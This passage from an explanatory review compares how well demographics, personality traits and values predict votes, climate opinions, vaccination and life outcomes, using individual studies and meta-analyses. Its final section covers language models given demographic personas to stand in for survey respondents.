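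The results were similar for how 1,892 people said they would vote next time. Demographics explained 1.8 per cent. Traits added 9.2 points when entered before values and 1.6 when entered after. Values added 24.1 points when entered before traits and 16.5 when entered after. Values were also the only block that predicted who planned to switch coalition, but only 3.5 per cent of respondents, fewer than a hundred people, planned to switch, which is too few to put much weight on the result.

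Demographics predicted poorly partly because of the country and the year. A similar list improves accuracy by about ten points in American elections. In Italy, women, older people and the better-off had traditionally leaned towards the centre or right, but the party system collapsed in the early 1990s and the new coalitions cut across these groups. Italy in 2000 was also 96 per cent ethnically Italian, and nearly everyone was at least nominally Catholic, so race and religious denomination, two of the best American predictors, could hardly have helped. Caprara and colleagues acknowledge that group membership may matter more elsewhere. They also left out church attendance and region, which might have helped.

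### Why values predict votes better than traits do

Traits and values are related, but not closely. Someone can be disorganised and still think order matters a great deal. In the study by Roccas and colleagues (2002) that the Italian research builds on, correlations between the Big Five traits and the values that resemble them ranged from 0.16 to 0.48.

Roccas and colleagues proposed that traits should better predict reactions people have little control over, while values should better predict things people do deliberately and feel a need to justify. In their data, traits explained about five times as much of the variance as values did in how often people feel cheerful and enthusiastic, and values explained about five times as much as traits did in how religious people are. Values should also predict voting better than traits do, because a vote is a deliberate choice between different political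 programmes. The same is probably true of most attitudes that surveys ask about.

Values also predict votes in other countries, though less well than in the Italian sample. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) used data on 20,464 voters from the 2014 European Social Survey. It placed the party each person voted for on two scales, using political scientists' ratings, rather than classing votes as left or right. The economic scale ran from redistribution and regulation to low taxes and free markets. The cultural scale ran from parties that favour wider personal freedoms, such as same-sex marriage, to those that favour tradition, authority and the nation.

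With age and gender already in the model, the ten values explained 8 per cent of the variance within countries on the cultural scale and 4 per cent on the economic scale. They explained only 1 per cent of the variance in how hostile to elites the chosen party was. Universalism was again the strongest predictor among the values.

The Italian figure for values, converted as before, is about 14 per cent. Several differences could explain why it is higher than the European one. The European survey measured values with 21 portraits instead of 40, and most of its value scales had only two items, with reliabilities from 0.40 to 0.72. Its voters also chose among many parties, and everyone who picked a given party received the same score, whatever their reasons. In the Italian study, students recruited people they could reach, who may have cared more about politics than the average voter. The European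 figures are therefore probably the better guide to the general population, while the Italian ones probably show better how much a longer questionnaire can explain.

Eight per cent is still high for research on values and behaviour. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen cite a study that compared people's values with more than 200 things they said they did, from hobbies to handling money. It found links this strong only for religious behaviour such as praying.

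Values explained more of the variance among people with a degree (13 per cent on the cultural scale and 10 per cent on the economic one) than among people without a degree (5 and 3 per cent). Caprara and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.204 for university graduates and 0.165 for everyone else. One possible explanation is that educated voters know more about where parties stand and can choose a party that matches their values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen point out that educated voters might also notice what their party's policies imply and adjust their values to fit. In either case, a demographic variable that predicts little directly can still affect how well other variables predict people's answers.

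### Broad traits and narrow ones

Traits did much better in *Self- and informant-reported personality traits and vaccination against COVID-19* (Arumäe, Realo and colleagues, 2024), which treated each questionnaire item as a small trait of its own. The study used personality ratings from 56,575 adults in the Estonian Biobank, a health research project that covers about a fifth of the country's adults. The questionnaire's designers had chosen its 198 items to overlap as little as possible. Medical records showed who had received at least one vaccine dose by May 2022.

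About 87 per cent of the participants had been vaccinated, so a model could have scored well by always guessing "vaccinated". To prevent this, the researchers kept all the unvaccinated people and drew an equal number of vaccinated ones at random, which made the baseline accuracy 50 per cent. They fitted elastic net models, a type of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors and drops many of them. They trained each model on three-quarters of the people and tested it on the rest.

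| Predictors | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, occupation, urban or rural home | 62% |
| 198 personality items | 71% |
| Both | 72% |

Adding demographics to the personality items gained one point, while adding the personality items to demographics gained ten. The items must therefore have contained nearly all the useful information in the demographic variables, and a good deal more.

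The Big Five barely predicted vaccination. When Arumäe and colleagues combined items into five broad scores, adjusted for age, sex and education, the best accuracy was 54 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the 198 items with the same adjustment. Averaging the items lost much of the information. For example, vaccinated people were more politically liberal, which usually goes with high openness, but also more conventional and less rebellious, which goes with low openness, and a single openness score mixes these together.

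The best items include believing that all events can be explained scientifically, being a spiritual person, supporting liberal political candidates and respecting authority. In the terms used so far, some of these are values and some are attitudes, so they may not count as traits. Arumäe and colleagues note that belief in science and spirituality, both among the strongest predictors, don't fit into any of the Big Five. Their result is good evidence that detailed questions about a person predict better than five demographic facts, but weaker evidence for personality traits in the narrow sense.

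Questions more closely related to the outcome predict it even better. Arumäe and colleagues cite an American study that predicted vaccine acceptance with 91 per cent accuracy from people's views about vaccines and about how the authorities developed and distributed them, with trust in vaccines contributing most. They add that this does little to explain why some people distrust vaccines.

### When demographics come out ahead

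In one recent study, variables labelled "demographic" explained several times as much of the variance in students' opinions as personality traits added. Cox, Cocks and colleagues (2025, *Personality, opinion strength, and social media use*) asked 536 psychology students in Australia for their opinions on climate change, immigration, gender equality and religious freedoms. Demographics, entered first, explained 11.3 to 28.2 per cent of the variance. The Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy then added 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

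But the demographic block included which party the students supported, along with age, gender, income, education and whether they were religious. Cox and colleagues report how much each variable explained that the others did not, which shows how much the block would have explained without party.

| Opinion | All six "demographic" variables | Lost if party is left out | Remaining five variables | Added by eight traits |
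|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 23.6% | 19 | 5% | 6.3 |
| Immigration | 19.7% | 13 | 7% | 7.9 |
| Gender equality | 15.2% | 7 | 8% | 3.0 |
| Religious freedoms | 11.3% | 3 | 8% | 2.5 |
| All four combined | 28.2% | 18 | 10% | 6.3 |

Party accounts for most of the block's explanatory power on the two most partisan subjects. This isn't surprising, because Cox and colleagues took the topics from Vote Compass, an Australian website that shows voters how closely their opinions match each party's. Missing answers also reduced each regression to about 330 students, and those left out included students who supported a minor party or named no party. The remaining students were presumably easier to sort by party.

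Without party, demographics and traits look about equally useful. On climate change and immigration, traits added slightly more than the five variables other than party explained, even though traits were entered last and anything that traits and party both explained was credited to party. Demographics did better on gender equality and religious freedoms, where the question directly concerns a demographic group. Gender alone explained about 5 points on gender equality, and being religious explained about 5 on religious freedoms.

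Chance also inflates the traits' contribution, because Cox and colleagues fitted and scored their regressions on the same students. With a sample this small, eight useless predictors would add about 2 points on average. The gains on gender equality and religious freedoms were not statistically significant and may be due to chance alone. The gains on climate change and immigration were real and came mostly from openness, narcissism and Machiavellianism.

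Whether demographics or psychological measures predict better also depends on the outcome when the demographics are defined more strictly. Marketers have long argued over whether to divide customers by age and gender or by "psychographics", meaning personality, attitudes and values. *Predicting consumer behavior and media preferences* (Sandy, Gosling and Durant, 2013) tested both on more than 45,000 people, for purchases and habits from lottery tickets and mobile phones to newspapers and television programmes. Both explained "surprisingly small amounts of variance". Demographics were better at predicting purchases of electronics, and psychographics at predicting which television programmes people watched.

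That split makes sense if money and stage of life limit what people can buy, while almost anyone can watch almost any programme. Those limits would also help explain why purchases identified a person's income group so well in Bertrand and Kamenica's tests. Opinions have no price, so by the same reasoning the results for opinions should be closer to those for television programmes than to those for electronics.

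In Williams and Garrido's comparison of how people judge faces, demographic similarity added nearly as much explanatory power as personality similarity had alone. The regression weight for personality fell only from 0.199 to 0.190 when demographics were included, so the two kinds of predictor gave mostly separate information.

### Predictors that repeat the outcome

Surveys measure traits, values and attitudes by asking people to describe themselves, often minutes apart and on similar scales. A tendency to choose extreme answers or a wish to look good will affect all of these answers and create correlations between them. The questions can also overlap in content.

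In *The relationship between personalities and self-report positive driving behavior* (2018), Shen, Qu and colleagues gave 421 drivers in Beijing a Big Five questionnaire and a scale of considerate driving. Age, gender and annual mileage explained 4.4 per cent of the variance in considerate driving. Adding the Big Five raised the figure to 32.1 per cent.

Nearly all of this came from agreeableness, which had a correlation of 0.55 with considerate driving and so explained 30 per cent of the variance alone. On the agreeableness scale, people report whether they are kind, considerate and cooperative. On the driving scale, they report how often they let pedestrians cross, give way to other drivers and avoid splashing people with puddles. People who describe themselves as considerate in general will probably also say they drive considerately. Considerate driving had no significant correlation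 with the accidents, penalty points or fines that the same drivers reported. Shen and colleagues suggest that courtesy may have little to do with accidents, and also mention that people may have answered to make themselves look good.

The increase from 4.4 to 32.1 per cent therefore mostly shows that people answer two questionnaires about being considerate in similar ways. This makes it a poor measure of how much better traits explain survey answers than demographics do.

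The best defence is to take the outcome from a source other than respondents' own ratings, as two of the studies above did. Arumäe and colleagues took vaccination from medical records, so respondents could not misreport it. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen's voters only named a party, which political scientists then placed on the scales. A habit of ticking extreme answers could not raise the result in either study. The Italian voters also reported a choice between two coalitions instead of a rating.

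Another way to reduce the effect of self-description is to have someone else rate the person. In the Estonian study, 15,244 participants had an acquaintance who rated them on the same items. When Arumäe and colleagues tested models separately within demographic groups, such as one sex or one level of education, 65 to 69 per cent of guesses based on participants' own ratings were correct, compared with 59 to 65 per cent of those based on acquaintances' ratings. Part of this drop must come from the smaller samples, since far fewer people had an acquaintance's rating. Self-description seems to explain only a modest part of the advantage over chance.

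Neither defence addresses the overlap in content between the value portraits and the parties' campaigns. One of the portraits for universalism describes a man who wants justice for everyone and thinks protecting the weak is important, and Italy's centre-left campaigned on social justice and welfare. Caprara and colleagues derived their hypotheses by matching the values to the coalitions' programmes, so the portrait and the campaign were bound to be similar.

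A predictor that resembles the outcome is useful, and fair to use, for guessing how somebody will vote. The resemblance weakens the case for using it to explain why people vote as they do, since it explains rather little to say that people vote for social justice because they care about it. The results above are therefore much better evidence about prediction than about causes.

### Long questionnaires against short lists

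The number of predictors was also unequal. Arumäe and colleagues compared 198 items with five demographic variables, and Caprara and colleagues compared 100 questions about traits and values with four about background.

Out-of-sample testing removes any advantage that the longer list of predictors gets from chance. The 71 per cent for the Estonian items comes from such a test. The Italian and Australian regressions had no separate test, but chance is much less likely to have inflated the Italian result. With 26 predictors and nearly 3,000 voters, chance alone would produce a pseudo-R² of about 0.01, compared with the observed 0.216.

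Personality data still predict more than demographics after a proper test, but people have to answer 198 questions to provide them. With five predictors each, demographics did better in the Estonian comparison, giving 62 per cent correct guesses against 54 for broad personality traits. The researchers had adjusted the traits for age, sex and education. That adjustment lowered the accuracy of the 198 items by about five points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole eight-point gap.

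A longer list of demographics may not catch up with traits and values. Kim and Zilinsky added seven more variables and gained 3.5 points of accuracy. There are only so many facts about social position to collect, and many of them overlap, as education does with income and occupation. Researchers have more questions to choose from when they ask what people think and feel.

Measurement error has the opposite effect, because people rarely get their own age wrong but a scale of two or three portraits is noisy. A predictor with a reliability of 0.5 will show only half the R² that a perfect measure would. In the Italian study, reliabilities ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 for trait facets and from 0.61 to 0.83 for values. The European survey's values were less reliable than either. A short questionnaire therefore understates how much values can predict, while a question about age captures nearly all of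 age's predictive power.

### Demographics that act through values

Demographics could still be fundamental even if all these numbers are right. Growing up poor or reaching 70 may change a person's values, which may then determine how they vote. In a regression that includes both demographics and values, the effect would be attributed to values, even though demographics were the cause.

Background affects values. Smallenbroek and colleagues review past research and report that older people give more weight to benevolence, tradition and security, and younger people to achievement. People of higher social position care less about security and more about choosing their own way in life. Such links can reduce a demographic variable's weight in a regression once traits or values are added. Among the Beijing drivers, age had a weight of −0.187 when entered with gender and mileage, but −0.040, no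 longer significant, after the Big Five were included. Older drivers described themselves as less agreeable, so agreeableness accounted for most of what age had predicted.

For this reason, the relevant figure is how much demographics explain when they enter the model first. It counts all the variation in answers that is related to demographics, including any effect they have through values. In the Italian study it was 0.022, and adding values afterwards can't raise it.

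Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. In a chain where background influences a value and the value influences a vote, the share of the vote that background explains is the product of the two links. Sargisson and colleagues found that demographics and political orientation together explained about 5 per cent of the variance in altruistic values. If values in turn explain 14 per cent of the variance in votes, the whole chain carries 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7 per cent. Background would have to predict values far better than it does for this route to matter much. (Real cases involve several values at once, and a direct effect of background would add to the total, but neither changes the order of magnitude.)

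The same argument applies to traits. If cooperative people come to value universalism because they are cooperative, and vote centre-left as a result, then cooperativeness matters even though it adds almost nothing once universalism is in the model. This fits the Italian results, where most of what traits predicted overlapped with what values predicted. Caprara and colleagues think traits and values can influence each other, since people who often behave in a certain way may come to value it, which helps them justify the behaviour.

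Votes and opinions could also shape values. McCann (1997) found that in the 1992 American presidential election, people's choice of candidate changed their political values more than those values changed their choice. Caprara and colleagues measured values 9 to 27 months after the vote, so their data can't rule this out. They argue that Schwartz's values ought to move less during a campaign than the political values McCann studied, such as beliefs about what is good for the country, because Schwartz's values cover the whole of life. They also argue that if voting had shaped values, the link should have been strongest soon after the election, but the correlation between universalism and the vote was 0.26 after nine months and 0.28 after 27. That is some evidence against a temporary effect of the campaign, though it wouldn't detect the influence of a long-held party loyalty.

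Participants in the main Estonian sample described themselves between November 2021 and April 2022, months after vaccines became available to everyone, when most had already made up their minds. Someone who had spent the autumn arguing about vaccine rules might have been readier to agree that they rebel against authority. To check whether personality predicted vaccination beforehand, Arumäe and colleagues used data from 3,168 people in the Biobank, some of them also in the main sample, who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire between 2008 and 2017. Their broad traits and facets didn't significantly predict who would later get vaccinated. But this group included only 450 unvaccinated people, and the researchers didn't have enough data to test the questionnaire item by item, which is how personality had predicted vaccination best in the main sample.

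## Meta-analyses of attitudes, beliefs and life outcomes

Values and detailed personality items explain more than demographics in some direct comparisons but not all, so someone could cite only the results that support their view. A meta-analysis makes this harder because the researcher sets rules for which studies count, looks for every study that meets them, and averages the results.

### How pooling works

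*The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (Hyde, 2005) describes the four steps of a meta-analysis. Researchers search databases for all the studies on a topic and calculate an effect size, such as a correlation, from each one. They then average the effect sizes, giving larger samples more weight, and check whether the results vary more between studies than chance would produce.

Correlations need a small adjustment before averaging, because the sampling error of r depends on the size of r. Researchers therefore convert each correlation to

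z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

which has a sampling variance of about 1/(n − 3) in a sample of n people, whatever the correlation. Each study gets a weight of n − 3, and the average is converted back at the end.

Suppose three studies correlate age with the same opinion. The first has 103 people and finds a correlation of 0.30, the second has 403 and finds 0.10, and the third has 1,003 and finds 0.05. The simple average is 0.15, but the average weighted by sample size is 0.08. A writer who cited only the first study would say that age explains 9 per cent of the variance, when the pooled figure is less than 1 per cent.

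This calculation assumes that all three studies estimate the same true correlation. A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true correlation vary between studies, since age may matter more in some countries or with some question wordings. Each study's weight becomes 1 ÷ (1/(n − 3) + τ²), where τ² is the estimated variance of the true values, which makes the weights more equal. For the three invented studies, the usual formula gives a τ² of about 0.006, and the pooled correlation rises to 0.12.

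Pooling cannot include studies that nobody published. If journals prefer strong results, the average will be too high, however carefully researchers search.

### Belief in climate change

Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, pooled results on 27 variables from 25 polls and 171 academic studies, covering 56 nations. Their search for academic studies turned up 2,554 records, of which they read 383 in full. They also asked mailing lists of psychologists and environmental scientists for unpublished data.

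The table shows some of the pooled correlations. The last column is the square of each.

| Predictor | Correlation with belief in climate change | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.13 | 1.6% |
| Education | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| Income | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| Race | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Sex (women higher) | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Left-wing ideology | 0.15 | 2.2% |
| Support for a left-wing party | 0.30 | 9.1% |
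| Biospheric values | 0.25 | 6.4% |
| Hierarchical values | −0.26 | 6.7% |
| Individualistic values | −0.28 | 7.6% |
| Free-market ideology | −0.30 | 8.8% |
| New Ecological Paradigm | 0.49 | 24% |

Biospheric values concern protecting nature. The hierarchical and individualistic values come from a theory about how people think society should be organised. According to this theory, people who respect elites and the status quo are reluctant to believe that industry does harm. The New Ecological Paradigm is a questionnaire about how fragile the environment is and how far humans should limit their effect on it. It doesn't mention climate change, but the subjects are so close that its 24 per cent is weak evidence about values in general.

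Hornsey and colleagues list party and ideology among their seven demographic variables, and report that party has about twice the effect of any other. Without those two, no demographic variable explains even 2 per cent of the variance, while each of the four measures of values and free-market ideology explains 6 to 9 per cent. (The direction for race is unclear. The text describes believers as more likely to be white, but the coding implies the opposite.)

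The comparison somewhat favours values over demographics. The demographic figures come from polls of representative samples by five organisations, which had no reason to publish only striking correlations. The figures for values come from academic papers, where weak results are more likely to go unpublished. Polls also tend to measure an opinion with one or two questions, which makes every correlation smaller. But the figure for party comes from the same polls, and its correlation is more than twice that of age, so noisy polling can't be the main reason that age and education have weak correlations.

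Hornsey and colleagues found that views on climate were more closely related to party than to ideology, and infer that people's climate views follow their party more than their underlying outlook. But the results for ideology varied a great deal between samples, as measured by I² and similar statistics, and a simpler explanation is that the two figures cover different countries. The party figure combines only American and Australian polls, while the ideology figure combines American polls with a survey of 32 countries, in many of which left and right may not divide over the climate.

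The estimates of τ² give a rough range for the true correlations. About 95 per cent of them should lie between 0.18 and 0.41 for party, between −0.23 and −0.02 for age, and between −0.51 and −0.04 for free-market ideology. So party would have a stronger correlation than age in nearly any sample like these, but in some populations free-market ideology probably hardly matters.

### Support for climate taxes and laws

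A 2022 meta-analysis of people's support for taxes and laws to limit climate change combined 89 datasets from 33 countries, with 119,465 participants. It pooled the results separately for each of 15 possible predictors.

| Predictor | Correlation with support | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.02 | under 0.1% |
| Income | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| Age | −0.07 | 0.5% |
| Education | 0.13 | 1.7% |
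| Right-wing position | −0.18 | 3.2% |
| Self-enhancement values | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Self-transcendence values | 0.26 | 6.8% |
| Trust | 0.23 | 5.3% |
| Belief in climate change | 0.23 | 5.3% |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 | 23% |
| Belief that the policy works | 0.54 | 29% |
| Belief that the policy is fair | 0.65 | 42% |

Self-transcendence values include social justice, a world at peace and unity with nature. Self-enhancement values include wealth, power and influence.

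The demographic results closely match the earlier ones. Education is again the only demographic variable besides age to explain even 1 per cent of the variance in either table. Self-transcendence values explain about as much here as biospheric values did for belief. But education explains about twice as much as self-enhancement values, so psychological variables don't always explain more than demographic ones.

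The largest correlations are the least informative about people because they link opinions that are nearly the same, such as thinking a carbon tax is fair and supporting it. People's support correlated at 0.73 with their belief that the policy shared its costs and benefits fairly, but at 0.17 with their belief that it was fair to them personally, which suggests that they weren't simply judging the tax by what it would cost them.

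The researchers tested for missing studies with a method called trim and fill. It looks for a lopsided pattern, in which small studies with strong results have no counterparts with weak ones, then adds hypothetical counterparts and recalculates the average. It added one study for fairness, which lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.63, and one for education, which lowered it from 0.132 to 0.130. Missing studies therefore don't seem to explain the pattern of results, though the method can only detect gaps that are lopsided in this way.

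The 2022 figures also suggest that Hornsey and colleagues' result for party was partly specific to the United States. Right-wing position correlated with support for climate policy at −0.34 in North America, −0.15 in Europe and −0.09 in Oceania.

### Sex differences across many subjects

Climate is an unusually partisan subject. Hyde covered a much wider range, collecting 46 meta-analyses of sex differences in areas from mathematics and self-esteem to leadership, aggression and sexual attitudes. They contained 124 differences that could be classified by size.

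| Size of difference (d) | Share of the 124 differences | Most variance that sex would explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.35 | 48% | 3% |
| 0.36 to 0.65 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.66 to 1.00 | 6% | 20% |
| Over 1.00 | 2% | no limit |

The largest differences between the sexes are physical. Men and boys throw faster than women and girls by more than two standard deviations. The largest difference in an attitude concerns casual sex (d = 0.81), where sex explains 14 per cent of the variance, far more than in any of Desmet and Wacziarg's averages. For attitudes to extramarital sex (d = 0.29), it explains only 2 per cent. Sex would therefore look like a good predictor in a survey with many questions about casual sex, but in few others.

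An average can also hide large differences between situations. Studies of helping behaviour gave a pooled d of 0.13, but d was 0.74 when other people were watching and 0.02 when they weren't.

Ten years later, Zell, Krizan and Teeter (2015) published a metasynthesis of 106 meta-analyses, which covered 21,174 separate findings from more than 12.2 million people, according to The Journalist's Resource. Women In Academia Report's *University Study Finds Gap in Perception and Reality of Gender Differences* reports that men's and women's scores overlapped by 80 per cent on more than three-quarters of the psychological traits. An overlap of 80 per cent corresponds to a d of 0.5, so the result is consistent with Hyde's but doesn't go beyond it. Both reviews must include many of the same primary studies, so the second is a less independent check than its size suggests.

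### Well-being

In two meta-analyses from Hyde's collection, sex explains less than 0.2 per cent of the variance in happiness and life satisfaction. Among adults, the pooled sex difference was 0.03 for life satisfaction and 0.07 for happiness. Among elderly people, it was 0.08 for life satisfaction, based on 176 reports, and 0.06 for happiness.

The figures for traits come from a replication project that combined four American samples, not from a meta-analysis of separate studies. Soto (2021), *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?*, used data on 6,126 people who had completed the Big Five Inventory-2. Each person answered about half of the life-outcome questions.

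| Trait | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Neuroticism | −0.43 | −0.57 |

Neuroticism alone explains 18 per cent of the variance in life satisfaction and 32 per cent in happiness. When Soto controlled for gender, age, ethnicity and the other four traits, neuroticism still correlated at −0.26 with life satisfaction and −0.42 with happiness. So traits predict well-being far better than sex does, and better than they predicted Italian votes.

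Part of that lead comes from overlap in content, since the neuroticism questions ask whether people are often sad or anxious. But the figures for life satisfaction are probably too low, because that scale had a reliability of only 0.54.

### Death, divorce and occupation

*The Power of Personality* (Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues, 2007) examined three outcomes that researchers can check, unlike self-reported well-being and opinions: death, divorce and occupational attainment (how far people get in their careers). It compared personality traits with socioeconomic status (income, education and occupation) and cognitive ability as predictors of these outcomes. Nearly all the studies measured the predictors years before the outcome, and many controlled for other influences such as age, smoking or earlier illness.

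The original studies reported results in many forms, so Roberts and colleagues converted most of them to correlations. For occupation they used standardised regression weights, which give the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same.

| Outcome and measure | Socioeconomic status | Cognitive ability | Personality traits |
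|---|---|---|---|
| Death, correlation | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 (hostility) to 0.09 (conscientiousness) |
| Death, risk ratio | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.04 (low extraversion) to 1.15 (neuroticism) |
| Divorce, correlation | 0.05 | not pooled | 0.13 (conscientiousness) to 0.18 (agreeableness) |
| Occupation, regression weight | 0.09 for parents' status, 0.14 for parents' income | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The table leaves out minus signs. Higher status, conscientiousness and agreeableness go with less death and divorce.

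Traits appear to predict death better than social position does on one of two measures, the risk ratio and the correlation, and worse on the other. A risk ratio of 1.24 means that people of low status were 24 per cent more likely to die during a study. The size of the corresponding correlation depends on how many people die. If the poorer half of a population is 1.24 times as likely to die as the richer half, the correlation is 0.02 when 5 per cent of people die and 0.11 when half do.

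Much of the evidence on status came from general populations, including two American cohorts totaling about 2.5 million people. Many of the trait studies followed old or sick people, such as 174 kidney patients, among whom deaths were presumably more common. The correlations therefore probably overstate how well traits predict death compared with status.

Risk ratios have the opposite fault, because researchers often compare low and high status groups but report the risk for traits per point on a scale, which makes the ratio for traits small. In a Chicago study of 6,158 people aged 65 or over, the risk ratio for neuroticism was only 1.016, but the correlation with death was 0.07, larger than the pooled figure for status. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the effects of traits, status and cognitive ability are indistinguishable in size, which is a fair reading for death.

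Status may also have varied too little within the samples for its effect to show. One study followed 180 nuns, who had presumably lived on much the same income for decades. Another followed gifted children and found that the conscientious ones lived longer, while family status made no difference. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the typical trait study used an unrepresentative sample, whereas many studies of status and ability were nationally representative or very large.

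Traits have larger correlations with divorce than social position does, but correlations are smaller when few couples divorce during a study. In a Finnish study of 766,637 first marriages, couples in which the husband had a high income divorced at 0.55 times the rate of the comparison group. The correlation was only −0.02 because the study covered two years, and few couples divorce in that time. Social position predicted divorce at least as well as traits in a study that measured both in the same 286 couples over five years. The husband's education had a correlation of −0.31 with divorce, compared with 0.25 for his neuroticism and 0.22 for his wife's.

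For occupation, the figures for parents' status come from a study that also controlled for school grades, friends, ambitions and the person's own education. Parents' status helps children partly by improving their education, so controlling for education removes much of its effect. The trait studies controlled for fewer variables, and several had fewer than 130 people. The weights of 0.09 for parents' status and 0.23 for traits therefore can't be compared fairly, and 0.09 is probably too low.

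Family background is unlikely to explain most of what personality traits predict, including careers, because children from richer families don't have very different personalities. *The Relations Between Parental Socioeconomic Status, Personality, and Life Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found very small correlations between parents' socioeconomic status and children's traits, except for openness, and the result held in an online dataset of 2,183,377 people.

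### Replications and pooled raw data

Soto's project tried to replicate 78 published links between personality traits and life outcomes. About 85 per cent replicated, typically at about 80 per cent of their original strength. This suggests that most of the published links are real but somewhat overstated.

In the 2021 analysis, Soto calculated all 415 correlations between the five traits and 83 outcomes, from religious belief to criminal behaviour. Their average size was 0.175. Controlling for gender, age and ethnicity lowered it to 0.164, so these three variables account for little of what traits predict. Controlling for the other four traits lowered it to 0.076, because much of what each trait predicts alone is shared with the others.

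A newer analysis, *Personality and cardiovascular mortality risk* (2024), supports the link between conscientiousness and a longer life. It combined five cohorts totalling 43,027 people, mostly American, who were followed for an average of 12 years. Each extra standard deviation of conscientiousness was associated with an 18 per cent lower risk of dying from coronary heart disease, and controlling for health behaviour hardly changed this. But only 1,620 people died of the disease, so conscientiousness would still explain well under 1 per cent of the variance in who died of it.

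In *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, Beck and Jackson (2022) combined the raw data of 171,395 people from ten long-running surveys, rather than averaging published results. They tested whether the Big Five predicted 14 later outcomes, including health problems, work and volunteering. The raw data let them control for the same background variables in every survey. They note that the studies of personality and death in Roberts and colleagues' review used more than 50 different control variables in total, rarely in the same combination.

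They used propensity score matching, which compares people who later experienced an event with people who didn't but whose backgrounds made it about equally likely. They also used specification curve analysis, which runs the same regression with many different sets of control variables to see whether the result depends on which controls are included.

Traits still predicted later outcomes after these controls, and the links differed little between groups of people. In nearly half of the models, though, the choice of control variables affected the results, and adding or omitting certain variables could reverse the direction of a link. A single published study with one set of controls may therefore be a poor guide to these links, even with a large sample.

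### What pooled correlations leave open

Most meta-analyses pool one predictor at a time, and the results can't be added up. Suppose that four values each have a correlation of 0.27 with an opinion, about the average for the three kinds of values and the free-market ideology in Hornsey and colleagues' results. If every pair of them also has the same correlation ρ, together they explain

R² = 4 × 0.27² ÷ (1 + 3ρ)

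If the four predictors are uncorrelated with each other (ρ = 0), together they explain 29 per cent of the variance. If ρ is 0.4, which seems plausible for beliefs about markets, hierarchy and individual freedom, they explain 13 per cent, even though the pooled correlations are the same.

The same calculation for age, sex, race, education and income gives 3.4 per cent if the five are unrelated. The true figure may be lower, because older people have usually had less schooling, and both age and low education go with scepticism about climate change. It may also be higher, because a single correlation misses patterns that aren't straight lines, such as the middle-aged differing from both the young and the old, and cases where the effect of one characteristic depends on another. For example, Hornsey and colleagues mention American research in which people who thought they knew more about climate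 change were much more likely to believe in it if they were Democrats or independents, but hardly more likely if they were Republicans.

Pooling studies also can't make up for places with no research. Americans supplied 48 per cent of the studies in Hornsey and colleagues' sample, and all of Soto's participants. In the meta-analysis of climate policy, 64 per cent of the sample came from Europe, one study each came from Africa and India, and none came from South America. Self-transcendence values correlated with support at about 0.3 in Europe and Oceania but only 0.07 in Asia, while trust correlated with support at 0.54 in Asia and 0.19 in Europe. These comparisons were exploratory and some regions had few studies, but if the Asian figure for values is right, values predict support for climate policy there no better than age does in the whole sample.

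## Language models given a demographic profile

In the past few years, researchers have begun to have language models answer surveys in people's place. They tell the model in the prompt that it is, for example, a 45-year-old white woman with a degree, ask it a survey question, and treat the reply as her answer or as a sample of what women like her think. Researchers call this kind of description a persona.

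For an average opinion question, a demographic profile explains about a tenth of the variation in people's answers. A regression given only that profile makes predictions close to the average. A language model has to give a complete answer, as a person would, so either something other than the profile supplies the rest of the variation, or the model's answers vary less than people's do.

### Silicon samples

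Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* and called the results "silicon samples". They gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of respondents to real American surveys. One backstory describes a young, white, upper-class man who is conservative and a strong Republican. The model then continued the text with an answer, so each human respondent had one simulated counterpart.

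Without a backstory, a model's answers reflect the people who wrote the internet text it learned from, who are not a fair sample of voters. Argyle and colleagues corrected for this by drawing backstories from a nationally representative survey. This weights each group by its share of the population, as a demographic forecast does, but uses the language model instead of past elections to estimate the group's support for candidates. The estimate is reliable only if the model's answers match each group's real answers. Argyle and colleagues call this match "algorithmic fidelity", and it includes the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background.

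In their first test, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list four words to describe the supporters of each American party. When simulating one strong Republican, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers then showed lists by GPT-3 and by real people to 2,873 judges, who thought that a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. But the task was easy for a language model, because one that had learned only stereotypes could describe a party's typical supporters well.

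Argyle and colleagues' backstories also included ideology and party, which predict Americans' political answers far better than demographics do. They said that matching a group's answers does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual. Later users have sometimes left out ideology and party, or used models to simulate specific individuals.

The method has spread to opinion polls, market research and social science experiments. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026), people typically use it to estimate the distribution of opinions, to find out how hard-to-recruit groups might react, and to try out a survey before paying for a real one. Nvidia has published millions of ready-made personas of invented Americans, in proportions that match the census, and the Salesforce researchers behind the SCOPE survey have released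 a million of their own.

### How much a profile can add

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) was among the first papers to measure how much a persona could contribute. It used ten datasets in which people had rated short texts, mostly from social media, for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The regression gave each text its own baseline to separate the text's effect from the rater's. The raters' characteristics explained 1.4 to 10.6 per cent of the variance in ratings in nine datasets and 0.5 per cent in the tenth. Differences between the texts explained up to about 70 per cent.

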